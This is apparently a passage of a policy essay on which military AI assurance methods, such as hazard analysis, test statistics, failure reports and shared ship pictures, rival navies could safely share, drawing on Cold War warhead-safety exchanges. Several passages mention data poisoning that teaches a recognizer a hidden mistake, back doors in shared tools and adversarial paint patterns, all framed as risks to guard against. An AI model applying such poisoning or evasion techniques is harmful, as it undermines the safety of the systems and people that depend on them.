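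*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the American research organization CNA, examines the political side of the problem through three older cases. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and Moscow refused within two weeks. From 1958 the two countries stopped nuclear testing for nearly three years while they negotiated a ban, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Between 1964 and 1966 they settled how far NATO could share American nuclear weapons without giving West Germany its own, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

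McDonnell concludes that cooperation is more likely to begin and last when neither side expects the other to gain an advantage, when leaders take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. He names safety and security agreements as good examples of cooperation with balanced benefits. The benefits were roughly balanced with Russia, but the Bush administration would not even call the past work with China beneficial. Whether the benefits look balanced seems to depend at least as much on the partner as on the subject.

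The condition about cheating applies less well to safety technology. A country that accepts advice on locks and never installs them mostly harms itself, though an accident could also harm others. The country giving the advice has more to fear from a partner that uses the visits to spy. McDonnell similarly warns against arms control inspections so intrusive that they become a way of collecting intelligence.

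None of McDonnell's cases involved engineers working together on a device, so they cannot test Ding's claim about contact. They are more useful for showing what can go wrong at the political level. McDonnell advises governments to keep possible cooperation separate from their other disputes. The American and Chinese laboratories could not do this once an inquiry into satellite launches had expanded to include them.

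## Which military AI assurance methods could rivals share on the same principles?

Others besides Ding have looked to permissive action links for ideas about AI. Jason Matheny, who served on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and became president of the research organization RAND in 2022, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". In 2021 the commission recommended that sophisticated autonomous weapons have features to stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming them. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, presents such features as a way to keep these weapons from spreading. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks to argue that the United States may want its competitors to be safer but should avoid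 strengthening them.

On an armed drone, such a lock could be a circuit that passes a firing signal to the weapon only after receiving a valid code from a commander. It would work the same way whatever software picked the target, so an engineer could explain it without describing that software. A rival today would probably need only the idea, as the Soviet Union did in 1962. A lock inside the AI software would be much weaker, because anyone with a copy of the software could try to remove the lock.

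Even a perfect lock would solve only a security problem. It would not stop a drone launched by an authorized crew from mistaking a ferry for a warship. Evidence about that danger comes from assurance methods, such as tests, hazard analyses and safety cases (arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use). Such methods make up most of what rivals might usefully share about military AI.

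### What recent proposals would share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses possible areas of cooperation for four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues judged that cooperation would be easiest on research into ways to verify claims about AI systems and on written protocols and best practices. Shared infrastructure and the evaluation of models seemed harder, though they did not advise against either.

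Other writers disagree about whether rivals should share testing methods. RAND considered it safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical matters. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks sharing approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities could be among the most valuable results of talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would have the two countries exchange testing protocols and experience of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave.

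Part of this disagreement is about how much detail "testing" includes. Sheehan would use broader approaches if direct technical exchanges proved too risky, so his position is close to RAND's. Graded sharing could settle such cases because it treats a general test procedure differently from the results of a particular test.

These proposals mostly concern general-purpose AI models, and many of the dangers they discuss come from terrorists, criminals or the model itself. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* draws on more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries and sets aside topics that would be too sensitive. That approach is sensible for planning a dialogue but doesn't help much with weapons, where nearly every topic is sensitive and the problem is finding the less sensitive parts.

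### A drone over a disputed strait

Suppose a navy flies an armed drone over a strait that a rival also claims. The drone photographs the ships below, and a neural network trained on many labeled pictures sorts them into warships, merchant ships, ferries and fishing boats. When the network reports a hostile warship, an operator on shore decides whether to fire. Both countries would have reason to fear the drone's mistakes, since sinking a ferry could start a war.

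The table lists information about the drone roughly in order of how much it reveals. The order and the verdicts are inferences from the warhead record and the AI literature, and they do not appear in this form in any of the works above. The middle columns apply the five tests inferred from the warhead decisions, and the verdicts use the three classes of information under the 1994 agreement.

| Level | Separable from the weapon? | Exposes a weakness? | Already public? | Do both gain? | Could a third party misuse it? | Verdict |
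|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Yes | Hardly | Yes | A little | No | Free to the world |
| Shared vocabulary | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | No | Free to the world |
| Hazard-analysis and test procedures | Mostly | Only if specific to the drone | Mostly | Yes | A little | General methods free; military applications for specialists only |
| Summary results | Partly | Yes, if detailed | No | Some reassurance | Hardly | Specialists only, as a pass or fail |
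| Failure cases | Partly | Yes | After a public accident | Yes | Yes | Specialists only, as general lessons |
| Test data | No | Yes | Rarely | Unevenly | Yes | Never, except pictures of protected ships |
| Code | Only the test software | The drone's own code does | Some test software | From test software | Yes | General test software free; the drone's code never |
| Model weights | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Never |

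### Principles and vocabulary

A navy might announce that a person must approve every shot its drones fire. A rival would learn almost nothing from this about building a better drone. It could infer that jamming the radio link might keep the drones from firing, but any rival would try that anyway.

Governments have already exchanged principles of this kind. In 2021 NSCAI recommended that the United States affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. China did not agree at talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to a White House official quoted by The Washington Times (2024). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an agreement that also keeps AI out of nuclear command and control. MacCarthy and Schonander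 describe it more narrowly, as a mutual declaration without a formal commitment, and the words they quote support their reading.

NSCAI acknowledged that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they could still be stabilizing. They provide weak assurance because a rule that an operator must approve each shot does not show how carefully the operator checks the recognizer's output.

A shared vocabulary is useful because the same words can mean different things to each side. Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as Russian does. Numbers can be just as ambiguous. Two engineers could agree that "one error in a thousand" was acceptable when one meant pictures and the other meant ships. If the drone takes 30 pictures a second and its recognizer is wrong about one picture in a thousand, it makes a mistake every 33 seconds on average. If it is wrong about one ship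 in a thousand, it may go for days without a mistake.

Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have started on a glossary of this kind. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that they discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared definitions their governments had already published rather than trying to write common ones. This kept the work to public material and probably also avoided an argument over whose definition was right.

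### Hazard analysis

Some methods for analyzing hazards came from nuclear work. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), American nuclear researchers during the Cold War devised the first frameworks for assessing the risks of powerful technologies, and those frameworks still set the precedent for evaluating defense systems.

For the drone, an engineer could start with the event to prevent, firing on a ferry, and work backward. The recognizer must mistake the ferry for a warship, and the operator must fail to notice. Suppose that in clear weather the recognizer makes this mistake with 1 ferry in 100, and the operator misses 1 mistake in 20. The drone would then fire on 1 ferry in 2,000. In fog, the recognizer might be wrong about 1 ferry in 10, and the operator, who sees the same blurred picture, might miss half the mistakes. The risk would then be 1 in 20,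 a hundred times higher. (All these figures are invented.)

The analysis shows that the operator is a poor safeguard when fog affects both the operator and the machine. A rival could learn this from an example with an invented drone and then substitute its own figures privately, as the warhead specialists could with an invented container. The rival would gain a good deal of safety and little capability. If the analysis used the navy's real figures, however, it would show the rival what weather to sail in.

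### Test procedures

Testers also have to decide how many ferries the recognizer must identify correctly before anyone should trust it. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a ferry for a warship, its chance of getting 3,000 ferries in a row right is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. So 3,000 ferries without a mistake are fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The test has to use different ferries in realistic conditions, because 3,000 pictures of one ferry on a sunny afternoon would be very weak evidence.

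To meet the American warhead standard of one in a million this way, the navy would need about three million ferries. Warhead engineers could rely partly on physics, as they did with weak and strong links, instead of running millions of crash tests. Nobody has an equally good argument for a neural network that has to recognize ships in the real world. Methods for proving mathematically that an AI system meets its specification are severely underdeveloped for open-ended, safety-critical situations, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Test procedures therefore matter more for military AI than they did for warheads.

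The statistical methods are already in textbooks, so sharing them gives nothing away. But if the test plan for a particular drone includes ships with striped paint and lasers pointed at the camera, a rival who sees it learns what the navy is worried about. In *Topics for track IIs*, a guide to unofficial talks, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that even the news that a developer has begun testing for a dangerous capability may suggest that its system has it. They add that a detailed account of an audit could expose facts about a model's design or training data.

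Some test methods are also methods of attack. To test the recognizer, the navy might write a program that tries thousands of paint patterns until the recognizer classifies a warship as a fishing boat. A rival could use the same program to choose patterns for its own warships. Safety work on warheads rarely had this problem, because the main hazards were fire, lightning and age, and knowing how to test a container against fire does not help anyone start a fire. Thieves did look for weaknesses, but both countries wanted to stop them. In the strait, the country receiving the advice is also the one most likely to attack the drone.

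Even so, US goals for the talks with China included a "risk hierarchy" for military AI and an exchange of information on testing and evaluation, according to The Washington Times. The warhead record suggests starting with general procedures and an imaginary system. Specialists could discuss privately how to adapt those procedures to weapons, and each navy would keep its own test plan secret.

Some tests need both countries to take part. The rival may have drones in the strait too, and each side's aircraft might mistake the other's evasive turn for the start of an attack. Guest and Williams recommend cooperating on research into how AI systems behave toward each other, partly because one country may not be able to solve the problem alone. The two navies could simulate such encounters with simple stand-in drones, but using their real rules for opening fire would give away far too much.

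### Does a safer drone make a better weapon?

Suppose the drone encounters 1,000 ships, 10 of which are hostile warships. The recognizer detects 9 of the 10 but also mistakes 2 percent of the other ships for warships, so the operator gets about 29 alerts, 20 of them false. If an engineer then cuts the false alarm rate to 0.2 percent, the operator gets about 11 alerts, only 2 of them false. This puts far fewer ferries in danger, but it also means the operator can trust the alerts more and fire sooner. The change makes the drone both safer and more effective, whereas better protection against fire does not increase a warhead's yield.

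RAND gives similar examples from civilian AI. Training a model with human feedback can make it behave better, but it also makes it more useful, and users can steer it toward whatever values they like. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He suggests that Americans would want even adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". The principle is sensible, but safety and capability have no common scale, and the two gains would be hard to separate for the change to the drone.

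Sharing an assurance method helps a rival improve its systems less than sharing a technique designed to improve them. Learning to count false alarms properly doesn't teach a rival how to reduce them. But a good test can guide training. RAND notes that a test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks could help a developer train that ability into it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and that users can apply the same techniques. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" is useful in evaluations and has also improved its answers on many tasks. A method of counting errors is therefore safer to share than a difficult set of test questions.

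Guest and Williams name anomaly detection, which identifies when an AI system may be behaving hazardously, as a method that adds little to capability. On the drone, a similar check could stop the recognizer from labeling any ship unlike those in its training data. Like a weak link in a warhead, the check would stop the weapon from working in conditions its designers did not plan for. But a rival that knew what triggered the check could cover its warships with tarpaulins to make them look unfamiliar, so it makes sense to share the idea and keep the settings secret.

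Feaver's objection that helping with warhead safety may lead to more deployment also applies to military AI. In an early policy brief on AI safety among great powers, Imbrie and Kania noted that cooperation could reduce accidents but also help competitors field military AI faster. RAND adds that a somewhat safer but still unreliable system might go into service and cause a crisis.

The objection is strongest for techniques that fix problems. Testing can also discourage deployment, since a navy that finds its recognizer useless in fog may ground the drone. Major militaries also seem likely to field such drones with or without foreign advice. General test procedures therefore look worth sharing, though a commander who already wants to deploy might use a good test result as an excuse.

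### Summary results

The navy could announce that its recognizer had mistaken fewer than 1 ferry in 1,000 for a warship. This might reassure the rival that the drone was not a threat to its ferries and give the rival's engineers a figure to beat, but it would not make the rival's drones safer. Separate figures for sun, rain and fog would help the rival defeat the drone, while a single overall figure would not help much. Guest and Williams also warn that a rival who is more certain of a country's military capabilities may act more boldly.

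The rival would have little reason to believe the announcement. NSCAI recommended that the Departments of Defense and Energy develop ways to show other countries that an AI weapon works as intended "without revealing sensitive operational details". An information barrier for AI could be a sealed computer that runs the recognizer on a set of pictures and shows a green light if the recognizer makes few enough mistakes. Bucknall and colleagues report early prototypes of secure test environments that keep the test data private.

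The two sides would have to agree on who builds the box, as with plutonium, and also on who chooses the pictures. The navy could pick easy ones, while its rival could fill the set with ships in one kind of camouflage and learn from the light whether that camouflage worked. A computer could draw pictures at random from a pool that both sides had filled, but even then the navy would be wise to allow only one test of each version.

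The other difficulty is that software is easy to change. A plutonium pit in a sealed container remains the same pit, but a navy can test one recognizer and install another overnight. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can show whether two files are identical without revealing their contents. Someone would still have to read the hash from the drone itself, and a dishonest navy could program the drone to report the wrong hash. Even an honest navy would update the recognizer often, and each update would make earlier test results less relevant.

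Summary results are therefore useful mainly as a pass or fail among specialists who understand the test. Research on how to verify those results is easier to share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws, so that neither side can easily hide a back door in the tools.

### Failure cases

Several proposals focus on failures, because engineers learn a lot from them. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) suggests that US and Chinese researchers track incidents together, compare how their systems fail and hold joint red-team exercises. RAND considers incident reporting a fairly safe subject, and noted in January 2025 that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it. Bucknall and colleagues would start with a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules on who receives which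 details.

Suppose the navy discovers that its recognizer has learned to identify warships by their wakes. Most warships in the training pictures were moving fast, so the recognizer now mistakes fast ferries for warships. A rival could check its own recognizer for the same flaw without trusting the navy, as the Russians could with DMSO. Learning about this flaw would improve the rival's safety as much as anything else on the list.

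If a navy tells a rival that its recognizer mistakes fast ferries for warships because of their wakes, the rival could also learn to hide a warship by moving it slowly, since the recognizer may take a slow warship for a merchant ship. Reporting only false alarms may not prevent this, because false alarms and missed warships can have the same cause.

The navy can reduce the danger by repairing the flaw throughout its fleet before it shares the lesson. It could also make the lesson more general by advising the rival to check whether its recognizer relies on the background instead of the ship. AI researchers have published many examples of this kind of error, so the advice would reveal little. Or the navy could give negative guidance on the rival's own tests, though the rival could still learn the details by asking a long series of questions.

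Joint red-teaming would be safer on a stand-in recognizer trained only on public pictures. Some risk would remain, because a pattern that fools one neural network often fools another trained on similar pictures. The exercise could therefore produce camouflage that also worked against the real drone.

The navy has more reason to explain an error after an accident. If the drone sinks a ferry, other countries will know that something went wrong, and they may take silence as an admission that the navy fired on purpose. Explaining the error in general terms would then reveal less than it would have before the accident, and might prevent retaliation.

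### Test data

The navy should keep its operational data secret. Its own pictures of ships would help a rival test a recognizer, but would help the rival even more to train a better one. They would also reveal how sharp the drone's camera is, where it has flown and which ships it has rarely seen. Both countries might gain from an exchange, but the one with the poorer collection would gain more. The recipient would also face a risk, because the sender could alter some of the pictures to teach the recipient's recognizer a hidden mistake.

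Rivals could share pictures made for that purpose. Each country wants the other's drones to recognize its ferries, fishing boats and hospital ships, so each has a reason to supply good pictures of them. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 offers a precedent. It protects military hospital ships only if their owner has told the other side their names and descriptions, including their length and the number of masts and funnels. A collection of pictures would be a modern version of that notice, and the two countries could make it public.

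Sharing pictures would not stop a country from disguising a warship as a ferry, and might even help it do so. The recipient could reduce the risk from altered pictures by using the shared pictures only for testing and training the recognizer on pictures it took itself. Still, this is probably the clearest case in which two rivals could share military test data and both be safer.

### Code and model weights

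Some software for testing AI is already public. The British government's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation publishes Project Moonshot. An international network of AI safety institutes used both in a trial. Bucknall and colleagues think that general frameworks like these probably do not expose sensitive information. A program that tests an image recognizer by counting its mistakes would be much the same whether the pictures showed ships or cats.

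A navy should still be wary of running a rival's program on its own computers, since the program might copy files or hide a flaw. It could inspect the code, run it on an isolated machine, or write its own version based on the same idea. The code that controls the drone's flight, sensors and weapon is not an assurance method and should stay secret.

The weights are the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns, and they determine how it responds to a picture. With the navy's weights, a rival could install the recognizer on its own drones. It could also calculate which small changes to a ship's paint would most confuse the recognizer, and test millions of them on its own computers without the navy finding out. When VNIIA and Sandia swapped monitoring devices, each got hardware that it could study but would have had to build more of to use in large numbers. But a rival could easily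 copy the weights onto a thousand drones, and the navy could not get them back.

Letting a rival send pictures to the recognizer would be less dangerous than handing over the weights, but still unwise. With enough answers, the rival could train an imitation and search it for weaknesses. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access to the latest American models off the agenda even in civilian talks.

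MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open source, and that anyone who downloads such a model can change it without its developer's knowledge or control. Two rival navies might therefore build their recognizers on the same public model and inherit the same flaw. Reporting the flaw would help both navies and reveal little about either recognizer, though it might show which model the reporting navy had used.

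## Do the conditions that made the warhead exchanges possible exist for military AI?

Listing methods that rivals could share is of little use until their governments let specialists meet to discuss them. The United States and China began building official channels on AI in 2026, but they have not announced any joint work on testing weapons. The United States and Russia do not appear to have even a general dialogue on AI.

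### What the governments have agreed

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that week, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing and handling crises.

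The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither passage defines an incident or mentions weapons. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place separately from the presidents' next meeting.

That meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Bessent mentioned them in a television interview the next day.

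Bessent also described the understanding in two different ways. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the first version, a person would have to take part in every decision by a drone to fire over a disputed strait. Under the second, a navy could argue that sinking one boat is not a major operation and let the drone decide alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

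Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons there since 2014, and the United States and Russia have long opposed a binding treaty.

The Geneva talks are probably the main place where American and Russian officials discuss military AI. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could cover AI in nuclear command systems but has no timetable. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

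### Seven conditions compared

The table compares the United States and Russia in the 1990s with the United States and China, the only two of the three countries that have set up AI channels with each other.

| Condition | Warhead safety in the 1990s | Military AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A danger both sides admit | Accidents and theft | Loss of human control, in general terms |
| Specialists who know each other | Weapons designers had measured each other's tests | Many civilian researchers, probably few weapons testers |
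| Government ownership | State laboratories held the knowledge | Companies own the leading models |
| Settled secrecy rules | Decades old in both countries | Several overlapping sets of rules |
| Stable technology | Warheads stayed in service for decades | Developers replace models within months |
| Political cover | Support from presidents and ministers | Support from presidents, amid spying allegations |
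| Money | Russia needed it and America had it | Neither country needs the other's |

### A shared danger and the people to discuss it

Rady Ilkaev could propose talks in 1992 because Russia had a specific problem. Its crews had to take apart old warheads, and American crews were doing the same work. The danger that Trump and Xi have acknowledged is vague by comparison. Neither government has said that its own weapons might mistake a ferry for a warship, and each may be thinking mainly of the other's AI. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" because of their use in cyberattacks and said the best defense was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

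The presidents also disagree about what to do. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported both positions on the day they met. Their disagreement need not prevent technical talks, since the warhead specialists did not need a treaty on warhead safety standards. But officials would find it easier to approve an exchange on drone testing if both navies had first admitted that their drones make mistakes.

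American and Chinese AI researchers know each other better than American and Soviet bomb designers did in 1988. They read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and many Chinese researchers have studied or worked in the United States. But few of them decide whether a navy's drone is ready for use, and the people who do have far fewer chances to meet.

Some nuclear specialists have kept in touch. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes projects between a Stanford center and Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020. The unofficial nuclear security dialogue that NTI helped host near Beijing in July 2026 has met several times since 2018. These specialists could introduce AI testers to each other and advise them on working near secrets, but they could not do the testing themselves. If Ding is right, sharing complex safeguards would require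 close contact between the engineers who understand them.

### What private ownership changes

In the 1990s, the American government owned its warhead designs and the laboratories that worked on them. Once the departments agreed on a topic, they could send the people who knew most about it. But an American official today cannot promise China the results of a company's AI tests unless the company consents or a law compels it to share them. The company may refuse because the results could help competitors, worry customers or be used in a lawsuit.

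Even American companies find it hard to open their models to each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. An exchange involving a Chinese company and unpublished results would be much harder to arrange.

Private ownership matters less for a drone that recognizes ships. A navy has to decide whether the drone is fit for service, so its own testers should know how they tested it and how often it failed, even if a contractor wrote the software. These testers are the closest counterparts to the engineers at Sandia and VNIIA. A contractor can withhold its training data from them, but they know enough to discuss methods.

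General-purpose models are a harder case. If an army uses one to summarize intelligence reports, the developer understands the model far better than the army does and may update it every few months. A government-only exchange would leave out the people with the most useful knowledge. Developers could take part by explaining test methods they have already published, which would need much less legal review than disclosing new results.

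### Secrecy, export controls and spies

Warhead designers on both sides had worked for decades under strict secrecy laws, so they generally knew what they could not discuss. Military AI has no equally clear boundary between what can and cannot be shared. The same fact about software that recognizes ships might be a contractor's trade secret, a military secret or a published research finding.

American export law is another obstacle. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations treat helping foreigners test a weapon as a "defense service" that needs a license, and the general policy is to refuse such licenses for China. An American can publish a paper on how many pictures a test needs, and Chinese naval engineers can read it, but meeting those engineers to advise them on testing their drone may be illegal even if the conversation contains no secrets. Any exchange would need a legal ruling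 before the first meeting, and probably an exception from the president if it went beyond general methods.

Chip controls are more a political obstacle than a practical one, because specialists can compare test methods without the latest hardware. Bessent said in his interview that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a license. The United States also refused to let Russian laboratories have fast computers in the 1990s, and the warhead exchange continued. But American officials were not racing Russia to build better computers then. Today, they are likely to ask whether each shared method would help China catch up, and Chinese officials may suspect that American safety advice is meant to slow them down.

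Espionage is also more damaging for AI. A country that stole part of a warhead design still had years of engineering to do, whereas a country that copies a model's weights has a working model. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Specialists can avoid much of this risk by meeting in a conference room away from computers that hold models, but an intelligence service could still use the meetings to find people to recruit.

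### A technology that changes quickly

Advice about a particular AI model may be out of date before two governments have approved it. The warhead exchange agreement took sixteen months to go from the start of formal negotiations to entry into force, and an AI developer can replace its model several times in that period. This delay mattered less for warheads, because a Russian chemist who heard about DMSO in 2000 could use it on explosive that a factory had glued in place decades earlier.

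An agreement should therefore cover methods rather than named systems, because the same problems will remain after systems are updated. Fog will still blur images, operators will still trust a machine too much after it has been right many times, and testers will still need enough examples to detect a rare error.

Rapid change also makes sharing easier in one way. Warhead secrets stay dangerous for decades, but a navy might safely discuss a flaw in a recognizer that it has retired. It would first have to check that the new version had not inherited the flaw, as it could well have if the contractor trained both on the same pictures.

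### Political cover and money

Trump and Xi have given officials more encouragement than seemed likely a few years ago. Their meeting in Shenzhen was their third of the year, and they expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). But much of the goodwill depends on the two men, and Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as they were both in charge. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the September agreements because working-level contacts might make the relationship more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

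Presidential support may not protect the specialists if there is a spy scandal. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and an inquiry into Nvidia or AI theft could spread to a testing exchange, as the Cox inquiry spread from satellite launches to the nuclear laboratories. American specialists would be wise to have written permission for everything they discuss.

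Money would play a smaller part than it did with Russia. The small contracts that mattered to Russian laboratories in 1993 would hardly interest a Chinese defense institute or an American AI company. Equal funding would spare both sides the resentment that Olga Vorontsova remembered, and nobody would need to inspect a building to check what American money had paid for. But equal funding would also remove a strong reason to take part, so the specialists would have to expect to learn something.

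### Wait for the rivalry to end, or meet before a crisis?

The history of the warhead exchanges partly supports the view that such cooperation has to wait until a rivalry ends. Siegfried Hecker could not win Washington's support for wider contacts until the Soviet Union was collapsing. Nearly all the joint work on warheads came after the collapse, and most remaining nuclear cooperation ended when relations broke down in 2014. McDonnell judged in 2023 that the near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia or China were "very dim". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) argued after Trump's visit to Beijing in May that strategic competition was unchanged and that future engagement would aim to manage tensions and limit risks.

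The case for starting earlier rests on the Joint Verification Experiment, held in 1988, when each superpower still regarded the other as its main enemy. Without it, the laboratories would have begun in 1992 without knowing each other. McDonnell's own cases also show that rivals could reach limited nuclear agreements in the 1950s and 1960s. For AI, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

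Discussions between American and Chinese testers could help officials judge reports made through an incident channel. Suppose a Chinese drone sinks an American patrol boat, and Beijing reports within an hour that its target-recognition software made a mistake. American officials would have to decide whether to believe it. A tester who had spent a week discussing such errors with Chinese colleagues could tell them whether the explanation was plausible and what to ask next. The tester still could not tell whether Beijing was lying, because Beijing could invent a plausible error.

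The 1988 experiment shows that technical contact can begin before a rivalry ends, but relations were already improving. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan had signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles the previous December. Both governments also needed the experiment to settle a dispute over measuring nuclear tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such contact can begin at any time, or without a purpose that leaders care about.

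Starting too early is also risky. According to a history of nuclear diplomacy by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, China's weapons establishment once welcomed Americans to its most sensitive facilities. The Cox report then made those contacts a liability in both countries. A failed AI exchange could similarly make the next one harder to start.

Still, the case for meeting now seems stronger, provided that the first meetings are modest. The history is a much better reason to delay talks about real weapons than to delay talks about how to count errors. The meetings would also have a purpose, because the two governments have agreed to an incident channel and somebody has to define an incident and decide what to write when one happens.

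### An outline of a first exchange

The laboratories' approach in 1993 was to visit first, sign a short list of topics and then hold symposia on general methods. An AI exchange could have two or three meetings over six months, with perhaps ten specialists from each country. Most should be government weapons testers, with a few university researchers and someone from each country's incident channel. A civilian institute, like the one used in Ekaterinburg, would be a better place to meet than a military base.

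The topics below are a suggestion based on the 1993 list, and every exercise uses public or invented material.

| Topic | Joint exercise | What each side keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Compare published meanings of "incident" and "human involvement" | Secret rules for opening fire |
| Hazard analysis | Trace how an invented drone could hit a ferry | The hazards of its own drones |
| Test statistics | Judge the same made-up test record | Results for real recognizers |
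| Human reliability | Compare published experiments on how people supervise machines | Its own crews' error rates |
| Incident messages | Draft the first message after an invented accident | Where its drones fly and what they can see |

In the statistics exercise, both teams might receive a test record showing two mistakes on 600 ferries, both in fog. One team could report an error rate of 1 in 300. The other might notice that the testers had photographed only 40 of the ferries in fog, calculate an error rate of 1 in 20 for those conditions, and refuse to approve the drone for bad weather. The teams would learn that they interpret the same evidence differently, without revealing anything about a real drone.

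For the incident exercise, the teams could imagine that a drone has fired on a fishing boat at night. They would have to decide whether the first message should say if a person approved the shot, if the drone's owner has grounded similar drones, and when the owner will send more information. They would quickly find that Bessent's "human" rule can be read in two ways, and the exercise would let them discover that disagreement before a real incident.

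The exchange would exclude code, model weights, operational pictures and tools that search for ways to fool a recognizer. It would also exclude unreleased commercial models, so that companies could send a speaker without risking their products. It would involve no equipment swaps or contracts, which should avoid the liability disputes that helped end the warhead exchange.

McDonnell advises governments to keep the number of countries small and avoid negotiating in public. Both suggestions suit military AI, so Russia would need a separate exchange with the United States, perhaps starting with AI in nuclear command under the dialogue promised in Shenzhen. Each government should still publish the list of topics, because secret meetings between American weapons testers and the Chinese military would look very bad if a congressional committee discovered them.

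If the meetings went well, the specialists would probably want to go further, as the warhead specialists did, and discuss general lessons from failures each navy had already repaired. They would need a formal agreement that settles who may read a marked document, whether contractors count as participants and how American export law applies.
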